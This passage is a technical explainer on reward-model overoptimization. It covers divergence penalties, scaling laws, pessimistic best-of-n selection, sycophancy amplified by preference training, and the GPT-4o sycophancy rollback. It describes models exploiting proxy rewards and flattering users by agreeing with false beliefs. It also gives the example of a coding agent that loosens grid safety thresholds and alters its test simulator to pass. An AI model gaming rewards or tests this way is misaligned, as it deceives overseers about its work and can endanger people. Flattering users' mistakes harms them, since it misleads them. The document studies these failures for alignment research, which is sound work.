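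A short calculation shows which outputs a chi-squared penalty favors. Let $w(y)=\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ be the density ratio, and let the developer maximize the average reward minus $\frac{1}{2\beta}$ times the chi-squared divergence. (For small changes, half the chi-squared divergence is approximately the KL divergence, so β has a comparable meaning.) With a multiplier $t$ to ensure that the probabilities add up to one, the quantity to maximize is

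$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[w\,r-\frac{w^2}{2\beta}-t\,w\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $w(y)$ to zero gives $w(y)=\beta\,(r(y)-t)$. The ratio can't be negative, so outputs with a reward below the threshold $t$ get a probability of zero:

$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\beta\,\max\{r(y)-t,\,0\}$$

For a general order $\alpha$, the same steps with $w^\alpha$ in place of $w^2$ give weights proportional to $\max\{r-t,0\}^{1/(\alpha-1)}$. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang and colleagues prove that this truncated power law is optimal under a Rényi budget, unless the budget is large enough to allow a policy that returns only outputs with the maximum reward.

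Power laws grow much more slowly than exponentials. If one output's reward is 10 above the threshold and another's is 1 above it, their chi-squared weights differ by a factor of 10. At α = 4 the factor is 2.2. An exponential tilt at β = 1 gives a factor of $e^9$, or about 8,100. In the toy case at the beginning, output C had a reward of 3 and a base probability of 0.1%. At β = 4, the exponential tilt raises C's probability to 96.3%, while the chi-squared penalty allows it to rise to only 1.3%. With the chi-squared penalty, C reaches only 21% even at β = 100.

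For rewards with a finite variance, the chi-squared penalty also rules out the cheap gains of catastrophic Goodhart. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]\;\le\;\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\;\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(r)}$$

If rewards with the earlier $1/t^2$ tail are clipped at a million, their standard deviation is about 5, so a chi-squared divergence of 0.0105 allows a gain of at most 0.5. A KL divergence of 0.0105 nats allows a gain of about 20.

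The protection depends on how heavy the tail is. Without the cap, the $1/t^2$ tail has infinite variance, and the inequality gives no bound. The result of Zhang and colleagues requires the average of $|r|^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}$ to be finite. At α = 2 this is the variance condition, which the $1/t^2$ tail narrowly fails. The same tail meets the condition at α = 3, and heavier tails require a higher α.

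A stricter penalty limits how far the proxy reward can rise, but it can't ensure that the true reward rises too. As α grows, the exponent $1/(\alpha-1)$ goes to zero, and all outputs above the threshold get the same weight. Optimization then amounts to selecting outputs whose proxy reward is above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues proved that in this case, heavy-tailed errors leave no improvement in the true reward in the limit. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for a Rényi budget also concerns the reward that the developer optimizes, so it applies to the true reward only as far as the two agree.

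### Training with a Rényi penalty

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalties in training. They optimized a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model for up to 1,500 steps. They then evaluated the results on 128 held-out prompts, using a stronger reward model that they had not used in training.

Since common reward models appear roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, the researchers created heavy tails artificially. They raised the absolute value of each proxy reward to a power κ of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of outputs but exaggerates extreme scores. With κ = 8, a reward of 1 stays at 1, 2 becomes 256, and 3 becomes 6,561.

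Under the KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept increasing as the model moved away from its starting point, but the evaluator's score rose at first and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties with orders from 2 to 10, the evaluator's score typically rose and leveled off. Adding heavy-tailed random noise to the rewards, instead of raising them to a power, produced the same pattern.

The results fit the theory for heavy-tailed rewards, but they don't measure how often real rewards are heavy-tailed. The evaluator was also another reward model, which may share some of the proxy's errors. All runs used a penalty coefficient of 1, which is a much weaker restraint on rewards in the thousands than on the original rewards. A fairer test of the KL penalty would also have included larger coefficients.

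In a further experiment, the heavy tails came from the training itself. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to attack a reward model by passing it raw token numbers, without converting them to text and then back to tokens. Because the two models use different vocabularies, the trained model could produce sequences that scored highly but read as nonsense. Under the KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the score from a separate reward model eventually fell while the target reward kept rising. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, the upper tail was less pronounced, and both scores rose and then leveled off.

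The attack is artificial, since ordinary training gives the reward model readable text. But it exposes a limitation of measuring the reward tail in advance from base model samples, because optimization can lead to outputs that those samples would almost never include.

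## How far a learned reward model can be optimized

Optimizing against a reward model in small steps while tracking the true reward is a more direct approach than measuring reward tails in advance. The true reward typically rises and then falls. Where it peaks depends on how much data the reward model learned from and how it scores outputs that the base model rarely produces.

### Overoptimization curves

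Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every step, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labeled the better output in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

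With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two simple curves fit the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}}=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain at first grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, as it would for normally distributed rewards, but the term with $b$ later reduces it. The gain peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If best-of-n peaked at 3 nats (54 draws), the gain would return to zero at 12 nats (about 440,000 draws). For reinforcement learning, the gain falls more slowly and returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

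Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then found that it also fit at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their gold reward declined less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the second curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward.

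Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. If the noise and the true reward are independent and normally distributed, the true reward grows more slowly but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model exploited this until training collapsed.

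The peak can also be very hard to predict. Yano and colleagues derive a rough formula for best-of-n when correct answers have the higher average score and wrong answers the larger spread. If both scores are normally distributed, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at about

$$n^*=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

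If correct answers have a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, $n^*$ is only 7. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.2 instead, $n^*$ is about 268,000. A small error in estimating this standard deviation can therefore determine whether optimization should stop almost immediately or, in practice, never needs to stop.

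### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible outputs are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each output is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. The developer has $M$ comparisons between pairs of outputs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and a KL budget of $K$ nats. The average true reward can then exceed that of the base model by at most

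$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof has two short steps, one for each quantity in the minimum.

The first step uses the fact that no model's KL-penalized objective can exceed $\ln Z/\beta$. If we measure rewards from the base model's average, then $Z$ averages at most $e^{\beta^2\sigma^2/2}$ over the random rewards, and the average of $\ln Z$ is at most $\beta^2\sigma^2/2$. The gain is therefore at most

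$$\frac{K}{\beta}+\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}$$

for every $\beta>0$. The best choice, $\beta=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second step counts outputs. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different outputs, and on average at most $2pM$ of them suit the prompt. The labels give no information about any other output, so choosing one brings no gain on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected value of $G$, the highest reward among the suitable labeled outputs, or zero if all are below average. Since $e^{\beta G}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{\beta r}$ over these outputs, its average is at most $(1+2pM)\,e^{\beta^2\sigma^2/2}$. Taking logarithms and choosing the best $\beta$ as before bounds the gain by $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$.

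With a large budget, a developer could come within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the bound, even with noisy labels. They could compare every pair within a group of about $\sqrt{2M}$ outputs, which reveals the group's full ranking, and choose the best suitable one.

For the simplest case, $p=1$, the bound gives these values:

| Comparisons | Largest useful KL budget | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
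| 3,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.17σ |
| 30,000 | 11.0 nats | 4.69σ |
| 300,000 | 13.3 nats | 5.16σ |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the highest possible gain by 10% and extends the useful range of optimization by 2.3 nats. Doubling the highest gain possible with 30,000 comparisons would take about $6\times10^{18}$ comparisons.

The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. A linear fit of this reward against $\sqrt{\ln M}$ had an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 without label noise, and about 0.95 to 0.96 when noise changed a third of the labels. The results for tilting were nearly the same.

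This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, since a line in $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fit much worse. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because a line in $\ln M$ fit almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The experiment also used the gold reward to find the best n, which a developer without a gold model can't do.

The theorem also doesn't explain why the true reward falls. The ideal proxy in the proof gives every unlabeled output an average score, so excess optimization neither helps nor harms. Real reward models, however, often give unfamiliar outputs high scores.

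### Best-of-n with a proxy that is accurate on average

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues explain the decline for a proxy whose mean squared error under the base model is $\varepsilon^2$. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so the mean squared error over its answers is at most $n\varepsilon^2$, and the average error is at most $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and sufficiently large n, they bound the shortfall from a better model, up to constant factors, by

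$$\frac{C\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $C$ is the better model's average density ratio. A high $C$ means poor coverage, so the base model doesn't readily produce the better model's outputs. With more draws, the first term shrinks because the sample is more likely to include a good output, and the second grows because the sample includes more outputs that the proxy overrates.

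Suppose a proxy reward is perfect except on one output in 10,000, which is worthless but receives the highest reward, an error of 1. The proxy's mean squared error is only 0.0001. Best-of-10 sampling returns a worthless output 0.1% of the time, but best-of-10,000 does so 63% of the time.

The best n depends on both error and coverage, which developers rarely know for each prompt. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall of best-of-n shrinks only like $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ even with the best n, while another method's shrinks like $\varepsilon$.

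Good coverage matters even with a perfect reward. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) bounds how far best-of-n falls short of a better model. If the better model is more than $M$ times as likely as the sampled model to produce at most a share $s \le 1/2$ of its own outputs, then best-of-n with $2M\ln(1/\delta)$ draws falls short by at most $s+\delta$ on average. For $M = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this takes about 9,200 draws.

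### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues' alternative limits how much the system trusts high scores, separately from how many outputs it draws. It approximates the chi-squared-penalized model, whose density ratio is $\beta\max\{\hat r-t,0\}$ for proxy reward $\hat r$ and threshold $t$. (Their paper uses β for the inverse of this β.) The method works as follows:

1. Draw n outputs from the base model and score them with the proxy.
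2. Find the threshold $t$ at which the average of $\beta\max\{\hat r-t,0\}$ over these outputs equals 1.
3. Compute the largest weight that any output could receive, $\beta(R_{\max}-t)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward.
4. Draw a new series of outputs, and accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by this largest weight.
5. Return the first accepted output. If none of n outputs passes, return one more draw from the base model.

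Suppose four draws have rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and β = 5. The threshold is then 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. If 1 is the highest possible reward, the method always accepts an output with reward 1, accepts one with reward 0.6 a third of the time, and rejects the other two. Best-of-4 would always return the output with reward 1.

With rewards between 0 and 1, no output can be more than $\beta+1$ times as likely under the target model as under the base model. At β = 5, the worthless outputs in the previous example therefore stay below 0.06%, however many draws the developer makes. The number of draws needed grows roughly in proportion to β, whereas the same sampling procedure for an exponential tilt needs about $e^\beta$ draws.

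Up to constant factors, the shortfall is at most $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+C/\beta+\beta\varepsilon^2$. If β is too small, the method uses too little of the proxy's information, and if β is too large, it relies too much on the proxy's errors. Setting $\beta=\sqrt{C}/\varepsilon$ makes the last two terms equal and matches the best guarantee that any method can give. The developer still has to guess β, but drawing more samples can't push the shortfall above the bound.

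The experiments give evidence of this protection against bad proxies but show little advantage with good ones. For the language model Phi-3-Mini on grade-school mathematics problems (the GSM8K benchmark), best-of-8,192 with the weakest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while pessimistic selection raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimistic selection by 12.4%. Many differences were not statistically significant, and the reported results use the best β. Huang and colleagues note that their theory predicts good results for a well-tuned best-of-n when answers are either right or wrong.

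Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that this method is too conservative because it penalizes all unusual outputs, including excellent ones. They instead estimate how unfamiliar each output is to the reward model by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary outputs. The network predicts these features poorly on unusual outputs, and they subtract its prediction error from the reward.

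| Task and selection rule | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, reward only | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K, reward minus prediction error | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| GSM8K, prediction error only | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| BigBench-Hard, reward only | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BigBench-Hard, reward minus prediction error | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| BigBench-Hard, prediction error only | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The correction clearly reduces the decline. But on BigBench-Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, ignoring the reward and choosing the most familiar output worked best, so the experiment is better evidence that familiar outputs tend to be correct on these tasks than that the method can recognize a rare, excellent output.

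### When the result is a catastrophe

In the model of Aouad and colleagues, an output that nobody has labeled is as good as the base model's average. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a similar model but assumes that an arbitrary outcome is far worse than the starting point. A robot with random controls would fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximized an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a threshold $V$ between these two cases.

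They ask how much information about the true reward a proxy needs to avoid catastrophe if an agent maximizes it perfectly, with no KL penalty. Let $v$ be a slightly raised estimate of the true reward that results from maximizing an arbitrary reward. Let $p_{\text{att}}$ be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The proxy then needs at least

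$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\left(V\log_2\frac{V}{v}+(1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-v}\right)$$

bits of information. In the simplest case, the outcomes fall at random into $1/p_{\text{att}}$ groups, and only one group turns out to be attainable. The designer has to fix the proxy before knowing which, so it must rank a safe outcome first in most of the groups. The expression in parentheses is the cost per group.

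Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that manages software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then modifies the simulator to pass the tests. Designers could rule out this failure once they knew about it, but the paper argues there are too many possible failures to list.

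Nobody has measured the numbers that determine whether the required information is prohibitive. With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and $p_{\text{att}}$ of one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. The paper gets millions of terabytes by assuming that a single safe outcome takes terabytes to specify. But if a fraction $f$ of outcomes are safe, identifying one takes only about $\log_2(1/f)$ bits, so terabytes are necessary only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. The theorem also assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the rewards of others. An extension allows groups of outcomes with equal rewards, but real reward models generalize in more complicated ways.

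The paper's other main result is that limited optimization can still help. However tightly a proxy's information is limited, some proxy within that limit improves on the starting point at some tilt strength, provided that some of the initial policies are better than others. This matches the rise in Gao and colleagues' curves, but a developer can't use it to choose a proxy or decide when to stop. Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the proxy during use. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, with a new proxy for each, would add $b\,d\ln k$ to the gold reward if $a$ and $b$ stayed the same and the distances $d$ added up.

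### What average-reward curves hide

All the curves in these experiments show averages, which can keep rising while a rare harmful behavior becomes thousands of times more common. For example, suppose the proxy is correct for ordinary outputs, whose rewards follow a standard normal distribution, but one output in a million is harmful, with a true reward of −5 and a proxy reward of 4.

| β | Average true reward | Frequency of harmful outputs |
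|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 3 | 2.99 | 1 in 550 |

Without any harmful outputs, the average at β = 3 would be 3.00. The difference of 0.01 would be practically invisible on a graph, even though harmful outputs have become about 1,800 times as common. A noticeable drop in the average usually means that a large share of outputs has become worse, or that a smaller share has become much worse.

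The KL divergence does not show whether the proxy is accurate either. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues prove that if the true rewards are uniformly distributed, a proxy that ranks all outputs correctly and one that ranks them in exact reverse produce the same KL divergence at the same β.

More samples help only if they include the harmful outputs. Aouad and colleagues used 128 test prompts with 8,192 responses each, or about a million responses. In the example above, there would be a 35% chance that none of these was harmful, and tilting the samples would then give an estimated frequency of zero for harmful outputs at every β. Wang and colleagues propose choosing the tilt strength that maximizes the gold reward on a small set of base-model samples, which may also contain no rare harmful outputs. A gold model may also share the proxy's mistake. If it too gave the harmful outputs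 a reward of 4, the measured average at β = 3 would be slightly above 3.00.

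## Sycophancy as a tilted behavior

An average reward can hide a change in one unwanted behavior, so it helps to calculate that change directly. Sycophancy is a well-studied example. Shapira and colleagues define it as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, though the word often covers all kinds of flattery. In one of their prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds a guess that the answer is yes. A sycophantic answer confirms the guess, and a corrective one explains that it is wrong. A model's sycophancy is its probability of agreeing, averaged over a set of such prompts. Mistakes that the model would make without a hint from the user don't count.

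### The covariance formula

For a fixed prompt, let $g(y)$ be any number that describes output $y$, such as its length, or 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The average of $g$ under the tilted model is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Subtracting the base model's average, and using $Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta r}]$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g\,e^{\beta r}]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g,\,e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

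Tilting increases a behavior $g$ exactly when $g$ and the weight $e^{\beta r}$ have positive covariance under the base model, meaning that outputs with a high $g$ tend to have a high $e^{\beta r}$ too. For a yes-or-no behavior, this is equivalent to the odds formula for groups.

Differentiating the tilted average with respect to β gives an even simpler expression:

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(g,\,r)$$

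At β = 0, this covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the mean reward gap, where $p$ is the base model's probability of agreeing and the gap is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. The sign of the gap therefore determines whether a weak tilt makes agreement more or less likely.

Shapira and colleagues conclude from the factor $p(1-p)$ that a base model effectively avoids the problem if it is confident of the facts and so almost never agrees with a false belief. This holds only for weak tilts, since a strong tilt can make even a very rare answer common.

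For best-of-n, the weight $n\,u^{n-1}$, with $u$ the reward quantile, takes the place of $e^{\beta r}/Z$. The same subtraction gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]=n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g,\,u^{n-1})$$

### Why a stronger tilt can reverse the direction

The derivative depends on average rewards under the current tilted model, and these change as β grows. Shapira and colleagues illustrate this with a simple counterexample. Suppose agreeing answers always score 1, while correcting answers score 0, except for 1% of them that score 5. The mean reward gap is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 in favor of agreement. The two exponential moments are

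$$M_{\text{in}}=e^{\beta},\qquad M_{\text{out}}=0.99+0.01\,e^{5\beta}$$

At small β, the first is larger, so the tilted model agrees more often than the base model. The second overtakes it at β ≈ 1.04, and above that value the tilted model agrees less often than the base model. The table assumes that the base model agrees half the time. The last column shows the reverse case, in which correcting answers always score 1, while 1% of agreeing answers score 5 and the rest score 0.

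| β | Agreement when 1% of correcting answers score 5 | Agreement when 1% of agreeing answers score 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 1.04 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 3% | 97% |

In the first case, agreement peaks at 61% when β is 0.64. At that point, the tilt has made the high-scoring corrections common enough to raise the average score of correcting answers to 1, so the covariance is zero. Any further increase in β reduces agreement.

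The opposite case is the dangerous one, because a weak tilt gives false reassurance. As the tilt strengthens, sycophancy first falls from 50% to 40%, then rises as high-scoring agreeable answers come to dominate. These answers, which might be unusually eloquent defenses of the user's mistake, make up only 0.5% of the base model's outputs.

Testing with best-of-n can give the same false reassurance. In the mirror case, best-of-10 reduces agreement to 5%, because ten draws rarely include a high-scoring agreeable answer and usually include a correction. Agreement rises back above its original 50% only at n = 139.

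### How labelers' preferences become a reward gap

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a labeler prefers answer $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

A reward difference is therefore the logarithm of the odds that labelers prefer one answer to the other. A difference of 1 means that labelers prefer the higher-reward answer in 73% of comparisons, and a difference of 4 means that they prefer it in 98%. If real preferences fit this model and data is unlimited, the mean reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log odds that labelers prefer the agreeing one. Shapira and colleagues call this average the mixed-pair bias.

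Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with correcting answers and still have a lower average reward, because a few very lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose all correcting answers have a reward of zero. Nine tenths of the agreeing answers beat them two times out of three, which corresponds to a reward of 0.69. The other tenth are so absurd that they win only once in 1,000 comparisons, for a reward of −6.9. Agreeing answers then win 60% of all comparisons, but their average reward is −0.07.

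The example also shows that the mean gap can be a poor predictor of the effect of training at realistic strengths. The majority preference would have been a better one here. Tilting quickly removes the absurd answers, and the popular nine tenths then determine the result. Agreement rises above its original level once β exceeds about 0.03, and at β = 1 its odds are 80% higher than before tilting.

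Real preferences may also be inconsistent in ways that no single score per answer can represent. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the mixed-pair bias favors agreement by 0.32 while the best-fitting rewards favor correction by 0.07. They prove that this reversal can't happen if the bias is large enough relative to the reward model's errors. If all the probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and the model misjudges them by 0.02 on average, this guarantee requires labelers to prefer agreement by average odds of about 5 to 4.

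*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that labelers favor agreement. The team used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, in terms of 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

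In a second test, Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the sycophantic answer scored higher much less often, but still did in 45% of the hardest cases. Human labelers also became less reliable on harder misconceptions.

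Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a weaker and more uneven preference for agreeable answers. They took into account whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with a true claim is correct. The table shows how much more often the more agreeable of two answers was preferred than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
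|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

This weakens the idea that people generally reward flattery, but optimization can amplify even a slight preference. If labelers preferred every agreeing answer to every correcting one by 53 to 47, the reward gap would be only 0.12. A tilt at β = 20 would multiply the odds of agreement by 11.

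Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the misconception. The large figure for Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, is consistent with this. But the datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and participants, so the comparison doesn't test the conjecture. Using separate labelers would not necessarily remove the bias, because the labelers in the misconception experiment had not written the prompts.

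### Reward gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favor sycophancy, using question-answering prompts in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers by giving a language model different instructions. They then scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Agreeing answers had a higher mean reward than correcting ones on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and the share was similar for all three reward models.

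They next used best-of-n with a different language model, which they did not instruct to agree or correct. Sycophancy increased with n on prompts with a positive gap and decreased on prompts with a negative gap. This is good evidence that the gap predicts the direction of change, since the researchers measured the gap on one model's answers and tested the prediction on another's.

The 30 to 40% figure is less certain. The instruction to agree probably also made answers more encouraging, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. A reward model that only rewards a warm style would therefore appear to favor agreement. Some prompts also contain no false belief, such as one in which the user guesses that the model's favorite color is blue.

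The method is also poor at finding the mirror case. If 1% of agreeing answers score very high, a sample of 64 contains none of them 53% of the time. Even if the sample included one that scores 5, the average would be only 0.08, far below the correcting answers' average of 1. The measured gap would suggest less sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues also compared a model before and after PPO training and found more sycophancy afterward. The increase fits the general concern, but the measured gaps alone don't explain it, because most of them favored correction. Using the reward model for Claude 2, Sharma and colleagues had found that mimicry, in which the model repeats a user's mistake without correcting it, fell under best-of-n but rose during reinforcement learning. The best-of-n and reinforcement learning experiments started from different models, so the covariance between the same reward and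 mimicry could have differed between them.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide more controlled evidence that training can amplify such a bias. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a language-model judge favor sycophancy. For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model with a judge that emphasized it and another copy with a judge that emphasized its opposite. After 10 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than the second. The difference grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps and 3.0 after 1,000, by which point it was positive for all 20 values. Randomly chosen values produced effects in both directions. The growth with training fits the theory, but the final difference is small, and the researchers chose the 20 values because they expected them to increase sycophancy.

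### The smallest correction

A developer may want to prevent the reward from increasing agreement with false beliefs while keeping its other effects. Shapira and colleagues therefore look for the model with the smallest KL divergence from the tilted model among all models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base model does.

Splitting the KL divergence by group, as for the ceiling on rare events, leads to the answer. Let $q$ be the tilted model's probability of agreement, and suppose it is higher than the base probability $p$. A model that agrees with probability $a$ has a divergence from the tilted model of at least

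$$a\ln\frac{a}{q}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-q}$$

It reaches this minimum if it keeps the tilted model's relative probabilities within each group. For $a \le p$, the expression is smallest at $a=p$. So the best correction divides the probabilities of all agreeing answers by the same factor and scales up the rest.

Subtracting a constant λ from the reward of every agreeing answer does exactly this. It changes $M_{\text{in}}$ to $e^{-\beta\lambda}M_{\text{in}}$, and agreement returns to its base probability when this equals $M_{\text{out}}$. The required penalty is

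$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{M_{\text{in}}}{M_{\text{out}}}\right\}$$

In the mirror case, the penalty is zero at β = 1 and 1.70 at β = 2, so a penalty that a developer sets under weak optimization may be useless under strong optimization. The exact value also differs between prompts. Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs as a practical alternative, but it prevents an increase only on average.

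The correction controls how often the model agrees, but not which agreeing answers it gives. In the mirror case at β = 2, it brings agreement back from 97% to 50%, but 99.6% of the agreeing answers have a score of 5, compared with 1% under the base model. If those answers are especially persuasive, users may be worse off than with the base model, even though the rate of agreement is the same. The correction also leaves in place any sycophancy the base model already had.

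To apply the penalty, the developer needs a detector that recognizes agreement and must know which beliefs are false. Small detector failures can undo the correction. Suppose the base model agrees half the time and every agreeing answer has the same reward advantage Δ. A perfect detector would keep agreement at 50% for any β. If the detector misses 1% of agreeing answers, agreement rises to 71% at βΔ = 5 and to 99.5% at βΔ = 10, because the missed answers keep their full advantage.

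In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the reward model's internal activations to detect sycophantic answers, and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. They then asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the poem. With the original reward, the user's opinion influenced the feedback more as n increased, but the penalty reduced this influence.

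This is encouraging, but the experiment stopped at n = 32. Best-of-32 can make an answer at most 32 times as likely, so it would reveal few of the rare answers that fool the probe. Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle.

A penalty can also create a new problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a Llama model with a penalty on long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. A penalty on agreement might have similar side effects, because the probability it removes goes to the remaining answers in proportion to their tilted probabilities. If the reward favors vague answers over clear corrections, users will mostly get vague answers.

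Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers can't show whether a correction succeeded or shifted the problem elsewhere. Developers have to examine the optimized model's outputs and measure several behaviors at once.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because of sycophancy. It began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By April 27 the company had concluded that something was wrong and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

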